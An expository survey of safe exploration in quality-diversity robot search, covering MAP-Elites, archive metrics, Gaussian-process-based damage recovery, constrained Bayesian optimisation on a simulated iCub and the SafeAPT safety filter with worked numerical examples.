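# Safe exploration in quality-diversity search on physical robots

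## Behaviour search on real robots and what counts as safe

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a family of optimisation methods that produce a large collection of solutions, each different from the others and each good of its kind. For a six-legged robot learning to walk, an ordinary optimiser returns the best gait it found, while a QD method returns hundreds or thousands of gaits, such as walking straight ahead, backwards, in a left curve or on five legs. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that improves candidate solutions by copying and mutating them. In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which rewards a candidate only for behaving unlike its predecessors. In 2011 they added competition on performance among similar candidates. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, call the 2011 method perhaps the first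 true QD algorithm.

Roboticists want such collections because the best gait may no longer be best when conditions change. A robot with a broken leg can switch to a stored gait that relies less on that leg, and a planner can combine stored moves in sequence to get a robot across a room.

Safe exploration means keeping a learning machine within set limits while it tries actions whose outcomes are unknown. This can conflict with quality-diversity (QD) search, which finds varied behaviours by trying unusual ones, some of which make the robot fall over or walk into a wall. Most researchers have avoided the conflict by searching in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. On a physical robot, someone has to decide which trials to allow.

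### The search loop

In ordinary optimisation, a trial of a candidate θ (here, the parameters of a robot's controller) returns one number, the fitness f, which measures how well the candidate did. In quality-diversity (QD) search, a trial also returns a behaviour descriptor b, a short vector of measurements that records what the candidate did (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020, *Quality-Diversity Optimization*). The goal is to find, for every possible value of b, the θ with the highest f among those that produce that b. In *Vector Quantized-Elites*, Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025) suggest that for a mobile robot, the descriptor could be the coordinates it reaches and the fitness its average speed on the way. The user chooses the descriptor, which determines what behaviours count as different throughout the search.

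The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described in full. It divides the descriptor space into a grid and keeps at most one candidate per cell, the best found so far, called the elite. The filled grid is the archive. A batch of random candidates starts it off, and then four steps repeat:

1. Selection: pick a filled cell at random.
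2. Mutation: copy its elite and change the copy's numbers slightly.
3. Evaluation: run the copy and record its fitness and descriptor.
4. Insertion: store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the elite there, and otherwise throw it away.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the loop. Its set-up follows *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot* (Smith, Lim and colleagues, 2023), in which a four-legged robot walks for five seconds. The descriptor is the robot's final position relative to its start, and the fitness depends on how closely its final heading matches that of a smooth arc to the same position. In this example, the grid covers a square metre around the start in 100 cells of 10 cm by 10 cm, and the fitness is 180 minus the heading error in degrees.

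Controller A moves the robot 32 cm forward and 4 cm left with a heading error of 20 degrees. It scores 160 and goes into an empty cell. A mutated copy, B, ends 36 cm forward and 7 cm left with an error of 8 degrees. B falls in the same cell and scores 172, so it replaces A. A mutated copy of B, called C, ends 12 cm forward and 25 cm left with an error of 30 degrees. C scores only 150, and an optimiser looking for the best heading would have dropped it, but it is kept here because its cell was empty.

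Keeping C is useful later. Neighbouring cells tend to hold similar controllers, so a gait that fails as a way to move forward may be a good starting point for one that turns. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in a test with simulated neural networks, they found that most parents were near their offspring on the grid, but whole lineages spanned large parts of it. A safety rule that forbids one region of the grid may therefore also remove the ancestors of harmless behaviours elsewhere, though Mouret and Clune did not test this.

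Some archives store behaviours in an unstructured set instead of a grid. The search adds a new behaviour if its descriptor lies more than a chosen distance from every stored one, or if it outperforms its nearest neighbour.

### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers summarise an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a behaviour; after A, B and C, it is 2 per cent. The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues defined in their work on maze-driving robots, is the sum of the fitness of all elites, with empty cells counting as zero. In the example, it is 172 + 150 = 322.

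Because empty cells count as zero, filling one with a negative fitness lowers the QD-score. Smith and colleagues use the negative of the heading error as fitness, which gives B −8 and C −30, so adding C would lower a raw sum from −8 to −38. Anyone who wants the QD-score to reward variety has to shift the scale first. QD-scores from different papers are rarely comparable because they depend on the fitness scale.

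Coverage and QD-score cannot replace each other. Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites twenty times on the easiest of their three mazes, with 250,000 evaluations per run, a grid of 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, even though every cell was full, because many cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end.

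Papers also calculate coverage with different denominators. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses the total number of cells. Mouret and Clune use the number of cells that can be filled. They say a cell may stay empty because no candidate can produce its descriptor or because the search never found a candidate that can. Safety limits can leave a cell empty for either reason.

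### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives, for any input, a predicted value together with its uncertainty. It rests on an assumption of smoothness: similar inputs give similar outputs, and a function called the kernel, k, states how similar. Take n measured outputs y, a matrix K of kernel values between the measured inputs, measurement noise of variance s², and a vector k(x) of kernel values between a new input x and the measured ones. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction and its variance are

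μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

To illustrate the formulas, suppose gait speeds have a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s around their average, and a noiseless test measures one gait at 0.20 m/s above average. For an untested gait whose correlation with the tested one is 0.9, the model predicts a speed 0.18 m/s above average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 m/s. If the correlation is 0.1, the model predicts 0.02 m/s above average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s, so the test has barely reduced the uncertainty.

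Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to choose each trial, so that few trials are needed. It repeatedly finds the candidate that scores highest on an acquisition function, a formula that is quick to compute, then tests that candidate on the robot and updates the model with the result. A common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, μ + βσ, where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. With β = 1, the two gaits above score 0.22 and 0.12, so the method tests the familiar one. With β = 4, they score 0.35 and 0.42, so it tests the unfamiliar one. This bonus for uncertainty is hazardous on a robot that can fall, because the gaits with the most uncertain predictions are also the most likely to behave unexpectedly. A cautious method can instead use σ to reject candidates whose safety is too uncertain.

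The same methods can guide a QD search. Adam Gaier and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on the upper confidence bound, which takes very little computation, and then ran real evaluations on candidates drawn evenly from the resulting map. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues report that, on wing profiles, this filled all 625 cells with near-optimal designs in the number of evaluations a standard optimiser needed for one cell. Intelligent Trial and Error, a method for damaged robots, instead builds the archive in simulation first and then uses Bayesian optimisation to pick which stored gaits to try on the robot.

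### What changes on hardware

The first limit in moving from simulation to a physical robot is the number of trials. For a six-legged robot whose gait has 36 parameters, researchers typically allow MAP-Elites 20 million simulated evaluations to find about 15,000 good gaits, according to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues. At five seconds a trial, a physical robot would need more than three years of uninterrupted walking. Newer work uses fewer evaluations, but still far more than a short hardware session allows. In 2026, Bendib and colleagues used 200,000 per run for a grid of 2,500 cells, which would take eleven and a half days at the same pace. Two hours on a real robot allow at most 1,440 such trials. Because trials are so limited, several of the methods for hardware screen candidates with a learned dynamics model, a predictor trained on the robot's own data, before testing them on the robot.

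A quality-diversity (QD) search can run directly on a physical robot if the problem is small enough. In their 2015 paper, Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites on a soft arm made of three servo joints connected by washing-machine drain pipes. The descriptor was the horizontal position of the arm's tip, divided into 64 cells, and the fitness was the tip's height. With 640 evaluations per run, MAP-Elites found high-reaching poses across the whole width, including a stretch where a grid search of 729 evaluations found only a few. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary. Smith and colleagues later described their quadruped experiment as, to their knowledge, the first QD search run directly on a physical robot, but the arm experiment came eight years earlier. The arm was also an easy case for safety, because each trial set only three joint angles, within about 53 degrees either way, and the arm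 could not travel.

Behaviour search is harder on legged robots, most obviously because trials can damage them. Every trial wears the motors, and any trial may end in a fall or a collision. Mutation changes gaits at random, regardless of the risk of damage, so a change to a good gait can improve it slightly or flip the robot over.

Measurement noise is a less obvious problem. MAP-Elites assumes that running the same controller twice gives the same fitness and descriptor, which is not true on a real floor with real sensors. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, therefore treat both as probability distributions and define the QD-score through their expected values. Noise does damage because MAP-Elites replaces an elite only when another solution beats it, so a controller can keep its cell indefinitely after one lucky reading. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD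 Framework*, give the example of a robot that misreads its foot contacts. A fast four-legged gait registers as three-legged and takes over the three-legged cell. No true three-legged gait is fast enough to replace it, so the archive lists a three-legged gait that it does not contain.

Repeating evaluations addresses this problem, but repetition is especially hard on a physical robot. To score an archive fairly, Flageat and Cully re-run every stored behaviour 512 times, take the median results, and build a "corrected" archive from them. Doing this for 200 five-second gaits would take almost six days. Flageat and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer repetitions and can be used during the search itself. Their algorithm sets aside a quarter of all evaluations to re-test stored elites, and it keeps up to eight candidates per cell so that one can replace an elite that turns out to belong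 in another cell. It matched or beat the best earlier method on every benchmark task they tried. Even so, re-testing would use 360 of 1,440 trials, which is a lot for a physical robot, and the robot could fall during any of them.

The last difference is that a physical robot is harder to reset than a simulated one. A descriptor such as "where the robot ended up" is meaningful only relative to a starting state, and the usual algorithms assume that every trial begins from the same one. A simulator can restore that state with one line of code. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) point out in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* that on hardware, a person has to carry the robot back after each trial, perhaps thousands of times.

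Without resets, each trial starts where the last one stopped. Subtracting the starting position from the final one corrects the descriptor, but the robot's starting posture still varies. Flageat and Cully observe that a varying initial joint position affects some gaits far more than others. A robot with a hopping gait may fall if the wrong leg is raised at the start, while one that uses both legs equally keeps going. Dropping the reset therefore adds noise, especially to fragile gaits.

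### Limits on the body and limits on place

"Safe" covers two rather different demands on a walking robot, and they affect an archive in different ways.

A posture limit restricts what the body does, such as how far a joint bends, how far the trunk tilts, or how much force a foot or torque a motor exerts. Whether a gait breaks the limit depends, to a good approximation, only on the gait itself, so one that tilts the trunk by 40 degrees in one corner of the room will do so in the other corner too. Such a limit can permanently rule out some descriptor cells. Suppose one axis of the grid is the largest trunk tilt during the trial, in ten columns from 0 to 50 degrees, and the designer forbids more than 30. Four of the ten columns are then out of bounds, and coverage can never pass 60 per cent, however many trials are run. If coverage is measured in Mouret and Clune's way, against the cells that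 the rules leave open, the same archive could still reach 100 per cent.

Many posture limits leave every cell reachable. Smith and colleagues narrowed the range of every joint on their quadruped to keep the legs from striking the body, and narrowed the horizontal swing of the hips further to make the robot less likely to turn over. The descriptor was the robot's final position, and a robot with a shorter stride may still reach a given spot, though more slowly or with a worse heading. In that case, the limits lower the QD-score but hardly affect coverage. Software can also enforce joint ranges before the trial begins, whereas tilt and contact force depend on how the body meets the ground, so a method has to predict them or react to them.

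A location limit restricts where the robot can be, such as inside a marked zone, away from walls or off the stairs. Under such a limit, safety depends on both the behaviour and the starting point. Moving half a metre forward is harmless from the middle of a mat but causes a fall from its edge. Without resets, the starting point changes on every trial. Smith and colleagues gave their robot an exploration zone 0.5 m in radius, surrounded by a ring from which it could still recover. Under the versions of their search that had no means of returning it to the inner zone, the robot left both areas after about 100 evaluations on average, or little more than eight minutes of walking.

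### How a location limit thins an archive

Simple geometry shows which behaviours a location limit hits hardest. Let the safe region be a disc of radius R, let the robot's starting point be anywhere in it with equal probability, and let the behaviour be a straight move of length d in some direction. The starting points that work are those that still lie in the disc after a shift by d. They fill the overlap of two discs of radius R whose centres are d apart, a lens with the area

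A(d) = 2R² arccos(d / 2R) − (d / 2) √(4R² − d²)

for d up to 2R. Dividing by the area of the disc, πR², gives the share of starting points from which the move ends inside.

| Length of move | Share of safe starting points | Random starts needed on average | With a reset to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5R | 0.69 | 1.5 | always safe |
| R | 0.39 | 2.6 | ends on the boundary |
| 1.5R | 0.14 | 6.9 | never safe |
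| 2R | 0 | no chance | never safe |

Long moves therefore get the fewest trials. A cell for short steps can be tested most of the time, while a cell for moves of 1.5R can be tested from only one start in seven, when the robot is well off-centre and facing across the disc. With fewer trials, the search has fewer chances to fill the cell and to improve or re-test its elite. A location limit thus reduces coverage from the outer cells inward, whereas a posture limit removes particular cells and doesn't affect the rest.

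The least tested cells are also the most numerous. If the descriptor is the final position and the robot can walk as far as 2R in one trial, three quarters of the cells it could reach without leaving the disc lie more than R from the origin. Averaged over all the reachable cells, exactly one quarter of starts are safe.

A larger zone raises the share considerably. In the 0.5 m zone of Smith and colleagues, a half-metre move (d = R) has a share of 0.39. In a zone of 2 m, the radius that Lim and colleagues used for a simulated six-legged robot, the same move has a share of 0.84. The last column of the table shows that a reset to the centre makes every move shorter than R safe and every longer one impossible, so a robot that works without resets can in principle fill cells that a robot with resets cannot.

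The calculation assumes uniformly distributed starting points, which real searches will not quite have. If a method keeps drawing candidates until one is safe, and most candidates are short moves, the robot spends more of its time near the middle, where more candidates are safe. A preference for staying far from danger, such as the one Lim and colleagues build in, has the same effect. Starting points concentrated near the middle favour moves shorter than R and make longer ones even rarer. The calculation also treats the robot as a point that walks in a straight line and stops exactly where it should. A curved path can leave the disc and come back, and a noisy one can end outside the disc when it was predicted to end inside. A careful designer therefore keeps a safety margin at the edge, which rules out more long moves.

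### Safe learning and a safe archive

Safety during learning concerns how often the robot left the safe region, fell or needed rescue during the search. Safety of the final archive concerns what happens when someone later runs a stored behaviour. A method can have either without the other. For example, a search in simulation may crash the virtual robot many times without harm, then delete every behaviour that broke a limit. The remaining behaviours stayed within the limits in simulation, but they may break them on the real robot because of the reality gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the robot does.

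A physical search can run for two hours without an accident and still store gaits that are prone to falling, because it tries each gait only once. A gait that falls one time in ten has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single trial. To be 95 per cent sure of catching such a gait takes 29 trials, more than any two-hour search can give each entry in an archive of useful size. Selection makes this worse. Flageat and colleagues note that a very fast controller may also be more prone to fall, and if speed is the fitness, the insertion rule favours that controller whenever it happens to stay upright.

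A gait that kept the robot's joints and trunk within bounds during learning will probably do so again on similar ground. But it may leave the zone if it starts from a different position than it did during learning, so whoever uses the archive has to check the robot's position before every move.

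## Safety-aware damage recovery on a simulated humanoid

When a leg breaks or a joint locks, the gaits in a robot's archive no longer perform as they did in the simulator. The robot has to try some of them to find out which still work, and nobody can confidently predict how the damaged body will move.

### Intelligent Trial and Error

The best-known method for this problem is Intelligent Trial and Error, which Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They built an archive of gaits for a six-legged robot in a simulation of the intact machine. The descriptor was the share of time each leg spends on the ground, and the fitness was the distance walked in five seconds. Each of the six shares could take five values, giving 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the archive held about 13,000 gaits.

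Once the robot's performance drops, Bayesian optimisation takes over, with a Gaussian process that starts from the simulator's predictions instead of from zero. Let M(x) be the simulated fitness of the gait with descriptor x, y the results measured on the damaged robot, and m the simulated fitness of the gaits tested so far. The prediction is then

μ(x) = M(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

so the model learns only the difference between the simulation and the damaged robot. If a gait that leans on the broken leg covers less ground than predicted, the predictions for similar gaits fall too. The robot next tries the gait with the highest upper confidence bound, here written μ + κσ, and it stops when a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best prediction left in the archive. On the physical robot, with four kinds of leg damage, recovery took a median of 8 trials, or 66 seconds. The gaits it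 found were three to seven times as fast as a standard hand-designed gait with the same damage.

Nothing in this loop keeps the robot from a harmful trial, because the selection score has no term for force, tilt or falls. Cully and colleagues set κ to only 0.05 on this robot, so it mostly tried the gaits with the highest predicted speed, however hard they were on its body. When the robot flipped over and its distance measurement went wrong, they recorded a distance of zero, so the flip counted no worse than standing still.

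For a second robot, an eight-jointed arm, Cully and colleagues took the precaution of excluding from its archive every pose in which the simulated arm hit itself. But that check covered only the intact arm, and a joint stuck at the wrong angle can turn a harmless pose into a collision. They thought a single self-collision was unlikely to break the arm, but that hundreds could wear out its gearboxes. They also compared variants of their algorithm in simulation, because testing them on the six-legged robot would have taken months and repeatedly worn it out or broken it.

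### Adding safety to the archive and to the choice of trial

Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) addressed this gap in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*. They had in mind the iCub, a humanoid research robot that costs around 250,000 euros. They argue that checking each gait in the simulator first would not be enough, because the simulator models an intact robot, and a gait that is fast on the intact robot may harm the damaged one. They also rejected SafeOpt, which searches outwards from settings known to be safe, because such settings are hard to identify when the damage is unknown.

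The algorithm gives the archive an extra descriptor dimension for each safety measure, such as the torque on a joint. For a crawling iCub, the ordinary descriptor was the share of time each arm and leg spends on the ground, and the fifth dimension was the sum of the contact forces. Because force is a dimension, gaits with clearly different forces fall in different cells and remain available if the robot is damaged. If the archive only recorded force next to each gait's speed, MAP-Elites would keep the fastest gait for each contact pattern and discard a gentler one with the same pattern.

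During recovery, a separate Gaussian process models each safety constraint, alongside the one for speed. These models also start from the simulated values and shift as measurements come in. If a crawl lands harder on the damaged robot than in simulation, the predicted force also rises for similar crawls.

To choose the next trial, the algorithm uses expected constrained improvement, a formula that Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014) derived in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*. Let f⁺ be the best speed among the trials that met every constraint. A new gait's improvement is the amount by which it beats f⁺, or zero if it does not. Averaged over the model's uncertainty, this gives the expected improvement,

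EI(x) = (μ − f⁺) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f⁺) / σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Gardner and colleagues then count the improvement of any gait that breaks a constraint as zero. Writing cᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for "constraint i holds", and assuming that the models' errors are independent of each other, the average becomes

ECI(x) = EI(x) × p(c₁(x) ≥ 0) × … × p(cₙ(x) ≥ 0)

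For a force limit, c is the limit minus the force. The algorithm computes this value for every gait in the archive, runs the gait with the highest value, measures its speed and force, updates all the models and repeats.

### A choice between two crawls

The numbers in this example are invented. The force limit is 400 N, and the fastest safe crawl so far reached 0.10 m/s. The predictions have standard deviations of 0.04 m/s for speed and 60 N for force.

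| Crawl | Predicted speed | Predicted force | Expected improvement | Chance of staying within the limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 m/s | 460 N | 0.100 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Slow | 0.13 m/s | 320 N | 0.035 | 0.91 | 0.032 |

The fast crawl's expected improvement is almost three times the slow crawl's. Multiplying each by the crawl's chance of being safe reverses the order, so the robot tries the slow crawl.

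Small changes in the predictions reverse the choice again. If the predicted force of the fast crawl were 400 N, exactly at the limit, its chance of safety would be 0.5 and its product 0.050, so the robot would choose it despite an even chance of exceeding the limit. If the force stayed at 460 N but the predicted speed rose to 0.35 m/s, the product would be 0.040, and the robot would choose the fast crawl despite an 84 per cent chance of exceeding the limit.

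The formula therefore penalises risk but still allows it. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constrained Bayesian optimisation, where only the final solution must meet the constraints, from safe Bayesian optimisation, where every trial must. Despite its name, the safety-aware algorithm is the constrained kind.

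The independence assumption can make matters worse if crawls that turn out faster than predicted also tend to land harder than predicted. A crawl is then most likely to break the limit when it would bring the largest improvement, so the product overrates it.

The first trials are also hard to choose because, as *A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (2025) notes, f⁺ has no value until at least one trial has met the constraints. A newly damaged robot has no such trial. One remedy, used in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017), is to ignore performance at first and pick the candidate most likely to meet the constraints. Papaspyros and colleagues do not explain how their algorithm handles its first trials, when its safety models have the least data.

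### The crawling experiment

Papaspyros and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated iCub that had to crawl as fast as possible while keeping the summed contact forces within a limit. The archives held about 1,500 behaviours. The robot had one of four kinds of damage: a locked shoulder, a locked hip, a locked shoulder with an angled elbow, or all of these together.

The experiments compared the safety-aware algorithm with the original and with a multi-objective version, which maximises speed and minimises force. The multi-objective version searches for the best trade-offs between the two, from slow and gentle to fast and hard, and leaves the choice among them until the end. Each algorithm ran 20 times, for 30 trials a run, on four independently generated archives.

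The original algorithm exceeded the force limit in a median of about 29 of its 30 trials, whatever the damage, and most of the best gaits it found were unsafe. The multi-objective version exceeded the limit in more than 22. The safety-aware algorithm's median was below 10 in three of the conditions and 14 for the locked shoulder with an angled elbow. Adding a locked hip to that damage lowered the median to below 10, and Papaspyros and colleagues do not explain why. The differences between the algorithms were significant (p < 0.0001).

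This is a large reduction, but a third of the trials is still a lot of violations for a fragile robot. A trial just over the limit also counts the same as one far above it, and the count does not show when in a run the violations happened. Timing matters because a real recovery might stop after 8 trials, as it typically did on the six-legged robot. If most violations come early, while the safety models still rely on the intact robot's values, stopping early would avoid few of them.

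More trials might not end the violations either. In one simulated test, Gardner and colleagues' method broke the constraint in 14 of 30 evaluations, against 22 for random sampling. When they used it to tune nearest-neighbour search software on eight datasets, an average of 54 to 97 per cent of its evaluations broke the constraint, depending on the dataset. They attribute this to the best solutions often lying at the edge of what the constraint allows, so the search has to test both sides. The best solutions for crawling probably lie there too, since the original algorithm pursued only speed and ended up over the limit almost every time.

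The safety-aware algorithm also found the fastest safe crawls in all four conditions, though its lead was not significant for the locked shoulder with an angled elbow. This comparison heavily favours it, because a run in which 29 of 30 trials are unsafe has only one safe trial from which to take its best speed. The result therefore does not show how much speed the robot gives up by respecting the limit.

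In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) let simulated soft robots with failed actuators adapt their gaits, then replayed the tested gaits and accepted only those that strained the body no more than the damaged robot's original gait did. This restriction reduced the average recovery to just under half of what it was without it. Because the rule applies only to which gait the robot keeps, it doesn't make the trials themselves safer.

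Papaspyros and colleagues also did not compare their method with the simpler remedy of deleting every gait above the force limit from the archive and running the original algorithm on the rest. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from learning about safety on the damaged robot and how much from the simulated forces alone.

### The force limit and the missing robot

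Papaspyros and colleagues chose the force limit by hand, after preliminary experiments on how contact forces relate to behaviour at high crawling speeds. They did not derive it from the strength of the iCub's parts, so a trial they count as a violation would not necessarily damage the robot. A trial within the limit could still cause damage, because the sum of forces can stay low while one wrist takes most of the load.

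The experiment also had no reality gap, because the archive and the damaged robot both came from a simulator, so only the damage could make a predicted force wrong. Papaspyros and colleagues said they were confident that their algorithm was less likely than the original to damage the real robot, but they did not test it on hardware.

Other researchers have since used expected constrained improvement to tune controllers on hardware. Stenger and colleagues list its use on a computer-controlled machine tool and a quadruped. The quadruped learned to jump in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), which considers only failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic, a category that hardly includes damage to a humanoid that costs a quarter of a million euros.

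*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) uses a more cautious selection rule on a simulated six-legged robot. For each gait, a model predicts the fraction of a longer run that the robot will spend upright, and the rule subtracts part of the uncertainty from that prediction to get a score. After the first trial, the rule prefers untried gaits that score at least 0.70, and while any remain, it will not choose a lower-scoring gait for its speed. If none remain, the robot tries the gait with the highest score. Kim claims no formal safety guarantee.

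### The price of each further constraint

Each safety measure added as a descriptor dimension multiplies the number of cells that MAP-Elites has to fill in simulation before the robot goes into service. If every dimension has five values, as in the archive for the six-legged robot, the iCub's four contact measures give 625 cells. One safety measure raises this to 3,125, a second to 15,625 and a third to 78,125. The probabilities of meeting each constraint also multiply, so a gait with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of three constraints keeps only 73 per cent of its expected improvement.

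Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) object that each added constraint also makes the search on the robot less efficient. Their method, *SafeAPT*, replaces the product with a hard cut-off on predicted safety. Their main objection is that the iCub's archive holds the fastest crawls for only one goal, so a robot that suddenly needs to do something else needs a new archive, which typically takes several hours to compute.

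## SafeAPT: safe trials on a robot arm

Kaushik and colleagues designed SafeAPT so that one archive could serve many goals. The archive still comes from a simulator, but its fitness is a safety score, and SafeAPT does not use the goal until the robot starts its real trials.

### Worst-case safety as fitness

To allow for the reality gap, SafeAPT runs each candidate under many simulated conditions. A condition is one setting of the quantities that the designer cannot pin down. For an arm that plays table hockey, these might include the friction between puck and table. If s(θ, c) is the safety score of controller θ under condition c, with higher scores being safer, the fitness is the lowest score of all:

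F(θ) = min { s(θ, c₁), …, s(θ, c_N) }

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the score is the smallest clearance between the stick and an obstacle, and the descriptor is where the puck stops. Two strokes send the puck to the same cell. Under four friction settings, stroke A clears the obstacle by 9, 8, 7 and 1 cm, and stroke B by 5, 5, 4 and 4 cm. MAP-Elites keeps B because its worst case is 4 cm and A's is 1 cm, even though A has the better average.

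An archive of this kind can serve many goals because each cell holds the most dependable known way to produce one outcome. If the target moves, the robot looks in another cell. But the archive may not serve goals that depend on something the descriptor leaves out. For example, if a later goal requires the puck to arrive fast, the archive may hold only a slow stroke for that location.

Papaspyros and colleagues added a force dimension, which multiplied the number of cells. Using safety as the fitness keeps the number of cells the same but requires more simulations, since testing ten conditions takes ten simulations per candidate. The descriptor can also change with the condition. The same stroke sends a puck farther on a slippery table, for example, so the designer has to decide which condition determines the cell.

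Other methods for moving controllers from simulation to hardware also account for bad cases. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes EPOpt, which trains a controller on the conditional value at risk over a set of simulators, meaning its average result in the worst fraction of them. Another method trains an adversary to push the robot off balance. These methods produce one controller meant to tolerate everything, whereas SafeAPT keeps a whole archive and uses trials on the robot to choose from it.

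A worst case over simulations covers only the simulated conditions. If the real robot were one more random draw from the same range of conditions, a given behaviour would have a 1 in N + 1 chance of scoring lower on the robot than in all N simulated conditions, which is 5 per cent for 19 conditions. The chance is higher for behaviours in an archive if MAP-Elites uses the same conditions throughout, because it picks candidates that happened to do well in those conditions.

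The real robot may also lie outside the range of simulated conditions. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, varying the dynamics was not enough to transfer a controller to a physical quadruped. The researchers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then varied only what remained uncertain. If every simulated condition has the same error in its motor model, adding more conditions does not correct it.

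### The filter on the robot

On the robot, SafeAPT uses one Gaussian process to model reward and another to model safety. Both start from the simulated values, as the iCub's models did. The archive's safety value is a worst case, so the safety model starts out pessimistic.

Before each trial, the algorithm discards every behaviour that does not satisfy

μₛ(x) − κσₛ(x) > h

where μₛ and σₛ are the predicted safety score and its standard deviation, h is the safety limit, and κ is a number that sets the degree of caution. From the behaviours that remain, Bayesian optimisation picks one with the reward model. The robot runs it, measures reward and safety, and updates both models.

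The filter can give a different result from the product rule of Gardner and colleagues. In the following invented example, the limit is a clearance of 2 cm and κ is 2.

| Stroke | Expected improvement | Predicted clearance | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.30 | 4.0 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.0 cm | 9.1% |
| Gentle | 0.12 | 5.0 cm | 1.2 cm | 2.6 cm | 0.6% |

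The product rule gives the hard stroke 0.27 and the gentle one 0.12, so it selects the hard stroke. The filter rejects the hard stroke, however well it might perform, because the stroke's lower bound is under 2 cm.

Later trials can reverse the rejection. Suppose the arm tries the gentle stroke and measures a clearance of 6 cm, one more than predicted. If the model's errors for the two strokes have a correlation of 0.8 and measurement noise is negligible, the prediction for the hard stroke rises to 5.0 cm and its standard deviation falls to 0.9 cm. Its lower bound is then 3.2 cm, so the arm may try it. If the gentle stroke had cleared by only 4 cm, the lower bound would have been 1.2 cm and the hard stroke would still have been rejected.

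No such evidence exists for the first trial, so its safety depends entirely on the simulated values and on the initial standard deviation that the designer gave the model. If that standard deviation is smaller than the simulator's typical error, the filter accepts behaviours that it should reject.

### The bound for one trial

Kaushik and colleagues derive a limit on the chance of a violation from the assumption that the Gaussian process is accurate. In its simplest form, this means that the true safety score g(x), given the data so far, follows a normal distribution with the mean μₛ(x) and standard deviation σₛ(x) that the model reports. The chance of falling below the limit is then

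P(g(x) < h) = Φ((h − μₛ(x)) / σₛ(x))

with Φ as in the formula for expected improvement. For any behaviour that passes the filter, μₛ(x) − h is greater than κσₛ(x), so the fraction in the brackets is less than −κ, and therefore

P(g(x) < h) < Φ(−κ)

For κ = 2, the right-hand side is 0.023, or 2.3 per cent. The risk is much lower for a behaviour well inside the limit. One whose predicted score is four standard deviations above the limit has a 0.003 per cent chance of violating it. The bound is close to the real risk only when the search keeps choosing behaviours at the edge of what the filter allows, which is likely if the most rewarding ones lie there.

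The standard deviation also has to reflect the possible scores in the next trial. A Gaussian process may give a standard deviation that covers only the uncertainty about a behaviour's average score and leaves out the variation between runs. Suppose the uncertainty and the variation each have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The combined standard deviation is then 1.41 cm, so a margin of 2 cm is only 1.41 standard deviations, and the chance of a violation is 7.9 per cent instead of 2.3.

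### How the risk adds up

Each trial has at most a Φ(−κ) chance of a violation, so the expected number of violations in T trials is at most TΦ(−κ). By the union bound, the chance of at least one violation is also at most TΦ(−κ). Both bounds hold even though the trials are not independent, since each trial influences the choice of the next.

With κ = 2, a session of 15 trials has at most 0.34 expected violations. The physical QD search of Smith and colleagues averaged 600 trials, for which the bound at the same κ would be about 14.

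| κ | Highest chance per trial | Expected violations in 15 trials, at most | Expected violations in 600 trials, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.4 | 95 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.34 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 3.8 | 0.007% | 0.001 | 0.04 |

To keep the chance of any violation in 15 trials below 5 per cent, the chance of a violation in each trial can be at most 0.33 per cent, which requires a κ of about 2.7. For 600 trials, the limit per trial falls to 0.0083 per cent and κ must be about 3.8. Kaushik and colleagues do not give the value of κ they used.

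A larger κ makes the robot reject more behaviours. In the hockey example, κ = 3.8 lowers the gentle stroke's bound from 2.6 cm to 0.4 cm, so the arm could not try either stroke. Suppose an archive's predicted clearances are spread evenly from 2 to 22 cm, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Then κ = 2 excludes 20 per cent of the behaviours and κ = 3.8 excludes 38 per cent.

In practice the standard deviations differ, and they are largest for behaviours unlike any the robot has tried. A strict filter therefore penalises novel behaviours most, even though a QD search is meant to find them. The robot can still reach unfamiliar behaviours in small steps, because each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar behaviours, but those steps use up trials.

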